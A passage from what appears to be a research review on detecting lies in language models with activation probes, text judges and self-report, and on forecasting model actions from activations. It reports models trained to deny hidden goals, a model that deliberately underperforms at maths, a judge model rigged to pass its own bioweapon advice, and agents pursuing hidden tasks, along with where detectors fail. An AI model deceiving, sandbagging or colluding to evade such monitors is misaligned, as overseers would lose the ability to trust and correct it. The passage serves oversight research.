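$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. A probe can therefore read the correct answer from a model's activations even when the model writes a different one. But these models had only learned to make errors after a keyword,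 and the experiment gave them no reason to conceal what they knew.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that linear probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens pooled across harmless responses, so the threshold didn't correspond to a 1% false-positive rate for whole responses. After the correction, the share of lies caught in Apollo's role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

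The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, which is calculated without choosing a threshold. The corrected 1% applies to answers to everyday instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, and the probe may wrongly flag honest answers more often in a tense scenario.

### How four detectors work

Cooney and colleagues compared Apollo's probe with three other detectors.

The chain-of-thought judge needs no training. GPT-5.5 Pro, a model from OpenAI, reads the conversation, including the target model's written reasoning but not its system prompt. It rates its confidence that the target lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm. For one of the Gender Secret models, which deny knowing the user's gender, the judge can read the admission in the reasoning.

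To train the Apollo probe, researchers place the same factual statements after two kinds of system prompt, one asking for honesty and one for deception. They cut off the last five words of each statement, record the activations at one layer for the last five remaining tokens, and fit a classifier to separate the two conditions. Because the statements are the same in both conditions, the classifier has to rely on traces of the instruction. The probe rates a new reply by averaging its scores for each token of the visible text.

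The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question. To train the probe, researchers use a system prompt that tells the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The model says which country a famous city is in, and the researchers ask, "Did you lie in the last message?" They fit a classifier to the activation at the word "yes" or "no". An honest model and a persistent liar both answer "no", so the classifier can't rely on the word alone.

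The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, also asks follow-up questions, but about other subjects. After the suspicious reply, the model gets 50 fixed yes-or-no questions $q_1, \dots, q_{50}$. For each, the researchers record how strongly it leans towards "yes",

$$x_i = \log p(\text{yes} \mid q_i) - \log p(\text{no} \mid q_i)$$

and a logistic classifier turns the 50 numbers into a probability that the earlier reply was a lie. The idea is that having just lied shifts a model's answers to other questions in a recognisable way. This method needs the model's output probabilities but none of its activations.

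Cooney and colleagues trained the last three detectors separately for each target model, including the fine-tuned ones, and set their thresholds to flag 1% of Alpaca answers.

### Lying on instruction and lying after training

The first test, which Cooney and colleagues call Varied Deception, used models prompted to lie. It combined trivia questions with 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lies through pressure, role-play or direct orders. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie when challenged. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a public index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

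Median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the Apollo probe and 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The judge reached 0.98 on several of the most capable models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no chain of thought. Without that reasoning, a wrong trivia answer could just as easily be a mistake as a lie.

The second test used 13 model organisms, built from seven hidden behaviours and two Qwen models of 27 billion parameters. (One of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently enough.) The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden behaviour and, as a control, about things it had no reason to lie about. A Gender Secret model, for instance, also had to say whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The medians fell sharply from those for prompted lies on the same base models:

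| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Its low accuracy is therefore partly due to a threshold that doesn't suit these conversations. An overseer could choose a better threshold using labelled examples of the same kind of lie, but usually won't have them.

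The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because the judge reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The test therefore excluded any organism that also concealed its belief in its reasoning. Given this advantage, 0.82 is not especially high, though some of the labels may still be wrong.

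### Other kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that detectors fail on unfamiliar lies. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest answers by four open-weight models, in seven datasets. Two of the datasets, including a version of Gender Secret, come from fine-tuned models. In the others, ordinary models lie under instruction or pressure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes two of these. In "harm-pressure choice", a model answers a multiple-choice question differently than it does under neutral conditions. In the "convincing game", it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

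On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy close to chance. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall but failed on the hardest dataset, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered before. On that dataset, the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at the middle layer, and it had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

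Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a model that does not refuse harmful questions to check the supposedly correct answers in harm-pressure choice. For Llama, the checking model's answers conflicted with 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest answers, so a detector may be right when its output conflicts with one of these disputed labels.

If narrow training is the problem, more varied training data should help. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this with about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings. In one, a chess model faces shutdown if it plays too well. In another, a model representing a drug company has to explain a recall. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, rather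 than fitting a probe. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the rest.

Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of deception in the training data. On new types, AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't help with new types. So linear probes are not the only detectors that fail to generalise. Training on one kind of claimed inability, in which a model denied that it could handle drawings made of text characters, did help detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

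Prompting a larger model worked much better. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked simple questions about whether a transcript contained a lie. Models of all sizes did better when asked about "the AI" in a transcript than when asked "Did you lie?" These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because in some settings the system prompt includes an instruction to lie, which gives the answer away to any reader who sees it.

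### What the probes detect instead

A probe trained to detect lies may instead detect something that accompanied lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used role-play to look for such confounders. They gave three models 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as the default helpful assistant, which produced 8,916 responses. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the default assistant's answer, even if the persona would sincerely believe it.

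At first, most of the eight older probes did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the persona's system prompt, which came with every false answer and no true one. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the persona's prompt, so the flat-earther appears to say in one transcript that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round.

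They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with a likely confounder. In the first, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false. In the third, the true answer breaks a formatting rule. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". Four of the probes scored as follows on Llama:

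| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (honest or dishonest instructions) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Did-You-Lie probe's score of 0.328 means that it usually rated the flat-earther's true answers as more deceptive than the false ones. At least on Llama, the probe seems to respond to disobedience rather than to the persona's belief, which would be a defensible basis for defining a lie. When a character's private belief conflicted with the truth, the probe followed the truth almost perfectly, but it treated a correct sum in the wrong brackets as a lie. The DolusChat probe (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) was stable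 when the two answers shared a prompt, probably because its training pairs of true and false answers also share one. It still failed the compliance test, as did every older probe except one, which got the test of the persona's belief exactly backwards.

Von Klinski and colleagues propose a logistic regression probe on the activation at the end of the model's turn. They train it on simple statements about cities, translations and chemical elements, including negated ones. A third of the training data consists of questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that truth no longer correlates with obedience or likelihood. The probe's perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, since its training data removes those confounders. Its role-play result is more impressive because the training data contains no personas. The probe scored at least 0.900 on all three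 models in both role-play conditions.

The researchers still expect the Did-You-Lie probe to have weaknesses they haven't found. On Gemma 4, it passed all three confounder tests nearly perfectly but scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so at least one more confounder is probably at work. All the lies in this study also contradict common knowledge, so a second language model could fact-check most of them, but it couldn't fact-check a model's lie about its own goals.

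The wording of a reply is another confounder. In the Liars' Bench dataset of denied knowledge, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials, while most honest answers admit to knowing. A rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated 78 lies and 112 honest replies with the same text, "I do not know the answer." They then tested persona directions, which are the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. Three of these scored between 0.71 and 0.72, which is within the range of random directions, since the best 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733.

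A direction built to detect knowledge did better. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The resulting direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, above nearly all random directions. It was barely above them on Qwen and within their range on Gemma. Because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, even the better scores might partly reflect the kind of question.

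### Judges that read only the text

A black-box judge, which is given only the text, can detect lies surprisingly well even when the lie and the honest answer are word for word the same. A detector that reads activations should have its greatest advantage in such cases. In 2026 EleutherAI, a research group, took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and put the same reply after each: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie after the first 60 and honest after the others. Three language models that judged these conversations had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question itself gave about 0.82, because models learn from much the same text and so tend to get the same questions right.

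The questions differ from those of Al Zami and colleagues, and the judge in Liars' Bench failed on denials about hazardous topics. But a score of about 0.8 on identical text does not prove that a tool has found information that exists only in the activations. The comparison should include a judge that tries to answer the question.

EleutherAI ran this experiment as part of its work on Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors for three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, teams could question the model being tested and use a small trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, they could also use the tested model's activations and output probabilities. A simple judge supplied by the organisers had a mean AUROC of 0.961 on one validation set, Iris, but was only slightly better than chance on the other,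 Notus.

EleutherAI's own judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of bare claims. Finally, it classifies the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the order of the two options swapped. These steps raised the mean AUROC over both sets from 0.758 to 0.926. The white-box entry, which reached 0.945, combined the same judge with a linear probe and the suspect model's assessment of its own conversation, made in the role of an outside auditor. It used the probe only when the transcript involved tools and contained no claim the judge could check. The organisers' three baseline probes had mean AUROCs between 0.565 and 0.644.

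After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its probes on a collection of 28 kinds of deception. Each probe did very well on some kinds but systematically scored lies lower than honest answers on at least one. An overseer can't correct for this by reversing a probe's output without knowing in advance when its scores will be backwards.

Probes did somewhat better in the contest's final test. Al Zami and colleagues later ran tests on eight of its ten hidden datasets, where a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions averaged 0.784. That score would have placed fifth among the 30 published entries. The winner of the white-box track had the suspect model judge its own transcript.

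These contests favour a judge because most of the lies are about facts the judge can check. EleutherAI points out that an agent on a long task might deceive by leaving things out or slanting its report, without making a false claim. EleutherAI also expects a judge to struggle when the suspect knows much more than the judge does.

### Why detectors fail

The three main explanations for these failures are that the detector learned a correlate of lying, that fine-tuning changed how the model represents its lies, or that the test model was not lying in the first place. The first has the most direct evidence. In the formatting test, probes treated disobedience as dishonesty, and the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues carried over to settings that looked similar on the surface. The first explanation also accounts for much of the sharp drop in performance on models trained to lie. Cooney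 and colleagues repeated the Gender Secret test on an ordinary Qwen model that had only a system prompt describing the behaviour. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were again at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. Fine-tuning can't be why they failed here, because nobody had fine-tuned this model to lie.

The Did-You-Lie probe, by contrast, scored 0.85 on the prompted version and much worse on the trained one, so something about fine-tuning does affect this probe. A simple shift of the relevant direction is unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers trained a new probe on each organism. Perhaps an organism trained to deny its behaviour no longer processes the denial as a prompted liar does, but nobody has shown this directly.

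The third explanation applies to some test sets more than others. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information, about a quarter changed. They also describe a case in which a model picks an answer because a star marks that option, then justifies the choice by the content of the question. If the part of the computation that writes the justification has no access to the star's effect, the model is making up a plausible reason without knowing that it is false.

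Weak self-knowledge can also produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it said yes to 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models said yes to at most 2.5%. Follow-up questions are therefore a poor way to detect lies in Llama, which many popular model organisms are built on.

### The case for better detectors

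Those who expect detectors to improve attribute the failures to small probes and narrow data. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's Deception Team, argues that a model can learn to answer "no" to one question by reflex, but that strategic deception probably requires it to represent the truth it is hiding. A judge that reads text may also be unreliable in ways a linear probe is not, because a probe has no goals that could lead it to collude. To illustrate this, the team built a model that judges the safety of responses accurately except for its own advice on bioweapons, which it always rates as safe. The team concedes that probes may generalise worse than judges, which start with broad knowledge of the world, and calls for much larger and more varied datasets.

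Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, followed this up at FAR.AI with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the falsehood contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Their largest probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. To apply it, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "yes" and then "no" as the model's answer, and use the difference between the two probe scores.

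The researchers tested the probes on agents prompted to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. In the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe's AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language-model monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than that monitor did. However, the researchers set every detector's threshold on the test data itself. Accuracy was still rising with more training data when they used the full training set.

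The more relevant test for hidden beliefs, run on Qwen 3.6 27B, used seven of the organism types that Cooney and colleagues had built and one new type. The probes had no access to the organism's reasoning and had to distinguish denials of a goal it had from denials of goals it lacked. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, and 81% and 83% on the two Gender Secret models. This is strong evidence that probes can detect lies in most of these organisms, and that the earlier probes missed them because of how those probes were trained. The test may still be somewhat easy, because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

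A much simpler method did just as well. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{admits}) - \log p(\text{denies})$$

A model organism may deny its goal and still assign a higher probability to admitting it when it is lying than when it is honest. Across the eight organisms, this probability detected lying with a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe. Anyone who could see the output probabilities would have gained nothing from the activations here. The probe's advantage over self-report was clearer on some smaller models, in a test of whether a hint had made them abandon an answer they believed.

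The probe failed on the model organism that deliberately underperforms at maths, with an AUROC of 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which is some evidence for their explanation. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour into the context, which turns the denial into the kind of falsehood the probe was trained on. Researchers who explain a detector's misses by saying that the model wasn't lying need evidence of this that doesn't come from the detector.

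The eighth organism promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different persona for free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have found almost no sign of the hidden goal, although it was still in the model's weights.

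## Predicting text and actions before they are produced

A lie detector scores a statement the model has already made, but an overseer would often prefer to know what the model will do next, such as whether an agent is about to call a tool, abandon its plan or cheat on a test. To see whether activations can predict this, researchers save a model's activations at one moment, let the model continue, and record what it writes or does. They then train a classifier or other predictor to predict the recorded outcome from the saved activations, and test it on new runs.

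A good score means little by itself, because the preceding text also contains clues about what comes next. If two friends in a story have just quarrelled, anyone can guess without access to the network that the next event will probably concern their friendship. The predictor therefore has to outperform one that gets only the preceding text.

### What it means to beat a text-only predictor

Let $x$ be everything the model has read and written up to now, and $Y$ what it does later. The weights $\theta$ are fixed, so the activation is a function of the text, $h = f_\theta(x)$. If a probe $g$ forecasts $Y$ from $h$, then the rule $g(f_\theta(x))$ needs only the text and makes exactly the same forecasts. It follows that

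$$\max_{q}\, \Pr\big[q(x) = Y\big] \;\ge\; \max_{g}\, \Pr\big[g(h) = Y\big]$$

where $q$ ranges over all rules that use the text and $g$ over all rules that use the activation. No probe can beat the best text-only rule. If it beats one particular text-only predictor, the text contained the information too, in a form that this predictor failed to extract. Random sampling doesn't change the argument, because the activations before a random draw hold no trace of how the draw will turn out.

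The inequality above compares the best possible rules for one fixed model, which an observer could find only with unlimited data and computing power. An auditor who has seen only a few of a model's decisions doesn't know its weights, and can learn something about them from its activations. The inequality is therefore consistent with the limit on uplift that Zhong and colleagues proved, which allows a white-box tool to add information.

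A probe can be worth having if it beats a good text-only predictor. Running the model many times and counting the outcomes is the most obvious way to forecast from text, but it takes a lot of compute, while a probe takes almost none. The probe's advantage in accuracy depends on which text-only predictor it is compared with. For example, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply to forecast whether a model's answer will be correct. The activations beat a predictor with a few surface features by 0.243 in AUROC, but that predictor was barely better than guessing. They beat a classifier that weighs individual words by only 0.118. A fine-tuned language model is a stronger predictor still, and across different questions the activations did not beat every text-only predictor. They did carry a signal that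 separated right from wrong answers to the same question, but much of the probe's apparent foresight may have come from recognising hard questions, which a text-only predictor can also do.

### Paragraphs, events and whole answers

This line of work began by predicting single tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one activation of GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, reveals tokens at least two places ahead. At some layers, predictions made from one activation matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time.

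In ordinary text, this foresight fades within a few words. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes were trained to predict the token a given distance ahead, with five guesses each. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it overlapped with the accuracy of a baseline that uses only token frequency, at every layer of all three models. The probes were trained on only 1,000 sequences and had to choose from the whole vocabulary, so more data might extend the range somewhat. Rhymed verse is a special case because a model may choose the rhyme word early.

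Exact words are hard to predict, but a model's activations could represent roughly what it will write about before the wording is fixed. In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the gist of the next paragraph from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line before it. One method copied these activations into a second run of the model, whose prompt was empty apart from a blank line, and had the model generate text from there. The other used a trained linear map to turn the activations into a list of 1,024 numbers, which a separate model converted into text. The researchers then compared the meaning of each result with that of the paragraph Llama had written.

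| Source of the predicted paragraph | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the real paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map from activations | 0.55 |
| Llama rereads all the preceding text and writes again | 0.82 |

The activations at one position help prediction about as much as seeing the next five tokens. The prediction in the last row also uses only text, and it is far better than either decoder's. An overseer with the transcript and a copy of the model would simply run the model again.

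The decoders recovered subjects much better than details. A language model grader rated 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as at least in a related field, but only 3% as sharing moderately specific details with the real paragraph. For the copying method, the figures were 43% and 15%. Subjects were also the easiest part to guess, because the prompts asked for a piece with a given title and a list of topics. A linear map trained on the preceding text might have done as well, but the comparison didn't include one.

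Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the next paragraph becomes readable. They had Gemma 2 9B write about two set topics in turn, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture, and applied the copying method at each token around the break. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the blank line and 0.48 at the blank line. They conclude that the model does little planning ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph just before writing it. But the second topic was probably in the prompt from the start, so the information existed all along and only became easier for the method to read from a single position at the blank line.

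Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, make the comparison with text directly. They collected 500 stories from each of four open models (24 to 32 billion parameters), using the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship, the outside world or more than one of these. In a check on 30 stories, at least two of three human annotators accepted 92% of the marked events.

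At the end of each event, a linear probe on the activations predicted the labels of later events. The two rival predictors used the same kind of linear classifier but applied it to the output of a commercial embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers. One rival embedded the whole story so far, and the other embedded it in chunks and averaged them. Neither rival received the original prompt, but this didn't put them at a disadvantage because all stories had the same one.

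The score is average precision. All cases are ranked by the predictor's confidence that, say, the next event will change a relationship. Each case where it does is assigned the share of such cases among those ranked at least as high, and the score is the average of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about as much as the label's overall frequency. For the next event, the probes scored between 0.643 and 0.754, averaged over the three labels, while an uninformative ranking would score about 0.43 to 0.47. The table shows the probes' lead over the better of the two text predictors.

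| Events ahead | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.090 | +0.041 | +0.081 | +0.081 |
| 2 | +0.027 | +0.016 | +0.012 | +0.008 |
| 3 | +0.027 | +0.008 | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| 4 | +0.026 | −0.017 | −0.022 | −0.019 |
| 5 | +0.006 | −0.002 | −0.020 | −0.057 |

The probes beat both text predictors by a statistically significant margin only for the next event. Further ahead, the probes still beat the frequencies for at least four events in every model, but so did the embeddings. The probes may still have a small advantage in OLMo at two or three events ahead, since the error margins there only just reach zero.

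Marked events are 344 characters apart on average, so the probes' clear advantage covers perhaps the next few sentences. As a supporting analysis, Jung and colleagues also report a text predictor that embeds only the last three sentences. When it is included, the probes' lead over the best text predictor shrinks slightly to 0.079 for OLMo, 0.034 for Qwen and 0.066 for Mistral, and stays at 0.081 for Gemma. Nobody trained the embedding model to predict how these storytellers continue, and a language model fine-tuned on their stories might close the remaining gap. Jung and colleagues say that stronger text predictors remain to be tested.

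An overseer might want to know what a model's different answers to the same prompt will have in common before the model writes any of them. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) tests a way to predict this, which gives a broader but less readable forecast than the previous methods. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled four answers to each. They averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer, and then over the four answers. A second network, called a metamodel, learned to predict this average from the prompt's activations. They score it by $R^2$, the fraction of variance explained, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use for NLAs.

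On new prompts from the same source, the metamodel scored 0.874, compared with 0.784 for a linear map from the last prompt token. On 2,660 prompts from a catalogue of strange model behaviour, which it had not trained on, it scored 0.731. The forecasts were also quite specific, since for 53% of the catalogue prompts, the forecast was closer to the average for its own prompt than to the average for any other prompt.

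A forecast can have a high $R^2$ and still miss what an overseer cares about, because the language, subject and format of an answer probably account for much of the variance. He and Jiralerspong therefore trained linear probes to recognise behaviours, such as deception, in the activations of real answers, then applied the probes to the forecasts. Their baseline predicted the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations. The metamodel's forecasts did better than this baseline in all four groups of behaviours, though only slightly in some. The result supports forecasting the answer first, but because the baseline also uses activations, it doesn't show whether activations predict behaviour better than text does.

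Another of their experiments comes closer to settling that. They trained metamodels to predict Qwen3.5's answers from the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, given the same prompts. Qwen2.5 has no access to Qwen3.5's activations, so its own reflect only what a capable model can infer from the text. With 100,000 training prompts, Qwen2.5's activations gave an $R^2$ of 0.806, and Qwen3.5's own gave 0.856. For Gemma 4, a model from a different family, the scores were 0.819 with Qwen2.5's activations and 0.846 with its own. Most of what the metamodel predicts can therefore be predicted without the model's own activations. Using them cut the remaining error by about a quarter for Qwen3.5 and by less for Gemma 4, and a stronger outside model might narrow the difference.

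### Decisions and sequences of moves

For oversight, an agent's actions matter more than its prose, and one of the simplest actions is deciding to use a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models in effect make this decision before they start to reason. They fitted a linear probe to the activation just before the first reasoning token, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks of tool use. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

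These numbers are impressive, but the main results include no text-only baseline, and the decision is often easy to guess from the text. In one example, a user asks the model to play a children's song, and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe put the chance of a tool call at 16%, and the model declined. One benchmark mixes simple requests that fit a listed tool with requests that fit none. In the other, the list of tools is sometimes empty. A small language model that read the request and the list could probably predict most of the decisions, without any reasoning and without the target's activations.

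The probe's accuracy also dipped after the reasoning began, reaching a low about 5% of the way through, then rose to nearly 100% at the end. The dip shows only that the answer was harder to extract with a linear probe at that token. The text still contained the whole prompt, plus some reasoning, so an ideal reader would do at least as well as before.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that some of the reasoning may play no part in the decision. The early forecast agreed with the probe's reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the final reading almost always matched what the model did. Steering along the direction they found also changed some decisions, so that direction has some causal influence. Still, a decision can be predictable before it is final. If the request obviously calls for a tool, careful reasoning and no reasoning lead to the same action. Only cases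 where the first impression is wrong could distinguish a settled decision from a predictable one, and the early and late readings differed in up to a fifth of the runs.

A sequence of actions is much harder to forecast than one yes-or-no choice. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model is given a text map of a small grid showing walls, its own position and a goal, and moves up, down, left or right. The researchers took activations at three tokens, either before the model reasoned or after it had finished reasoning and was about to name its first move. A small transformer then used these activations to predict the next ten moves all at once. It could not use its guess for one move to work out the next, so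 any coherent route should come from the activations.

They count a forecast of $N$ moves as correct only if every move is right. Someone who guesses each move at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^N = 0.25^N$$

which is 25% for one move and $0.25^5 \approx 0.00098$, or about 0.1%, for five. The table shows the best decoder at each length for which the paper gives a figure.

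| Moves, all correct | Random guessing | Decoder | Activations taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 66.49% | After reasoning |
| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | Before reasoning |
| 5 | 0.098% | 7.3% | Before reasoning |
| 6 | 0.024% | 5.0% | Before reasoning |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.8% | Before reasoning |

The decoder becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts, but random guessing gets worse even faster. As a result, the decoder beats chance by a factor of 2.7 at one move, 75 at five and more than 600 at seven. An overseer who relied on the five-move forecast would still be wrong 93% of the time.

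The decay is easier to see within one set of activations. Before reasoning, accuracy falls from 41.5% for one move to 7.3% for five, so on average each additional move preserves

$$\left(\frac{0.073}{0.415}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.65$$

of the forecasts that were still correct. About a third of them fail at every further step. After reasoning, the decoder is better for up to four moves and worse from the fifth on. Arghal and colleagues suspect that reasoning shifts the activations from the wider layout of the grid towards the immediate move.

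Random guessing is also too weak a baseline, because it treats successive moves as unrelated. An agent crossing a room tends to keep going in the same direction. If the agent kept its direction at 74% of its steps, a forecaster that picked one direction at random and predicted it five times in a row would be right $0.25 \times 0.74^4 \approx 7.5\%$ of the time, slightly more often than the decoder. The 74% is invented, and the true figure would be lower in a maze than in an open room, but a baseline of this kind would be much more informative than $0.25^N$.

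An even stronger baseline would be an ordinary route-finding program given only the map's text. In pure mazes, where only one route leads to the goal, the agent's moves followed that route 66.6% of the time, so the program would predict two thirds of single moves there. That is about the same share as the decoder got right across all the grids after reasoning. The program wouldn't always do this well in open grids, where it would often have to choose between two equally short routes. Arghal and colleagues note that after reasoning, the model's own output probabilities put almost all their weight on one move, so anyone who can read those probabilities hardly needs a decoder.

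Another of their experiments in effect compared activations with text as predictors of the agent's moves. They trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the activations before reasoning, then measured how often the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. The average was 82.5%, compared with about 87% on the real map, so the text was the better predictor. The reconstruction did help with mistakes, since on average 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. The agent may therefore sometimes act sensibly on an imprecise picture of the grid. But some of these matches are bound to be coincidences, because a map with the goal slightly out of place will make some wrong moves look right.

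If an agent writes down a plan at the start of a task, one might hope to forecast its later actions from the traces the plan leaves in its activations. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long these traces last. They did not try to predict actions. Their agent, Llama 3.1 70B, carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an object and putting it away. Early in each task, they asked it for a step-by-step plan, recorded everything it did afterwards, and then replayed the same actions and observations to the model with the request and the plan cut out. Before each action, they compared the activation $h_A$ from the history with the plan to the activation $h_B$ from the history without it:

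$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

The contrast is 0 when the directions are identical. Averaged over 15 layers and 80 tasks, it fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second, a 4.1-fold drop. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell 5.6-fold.

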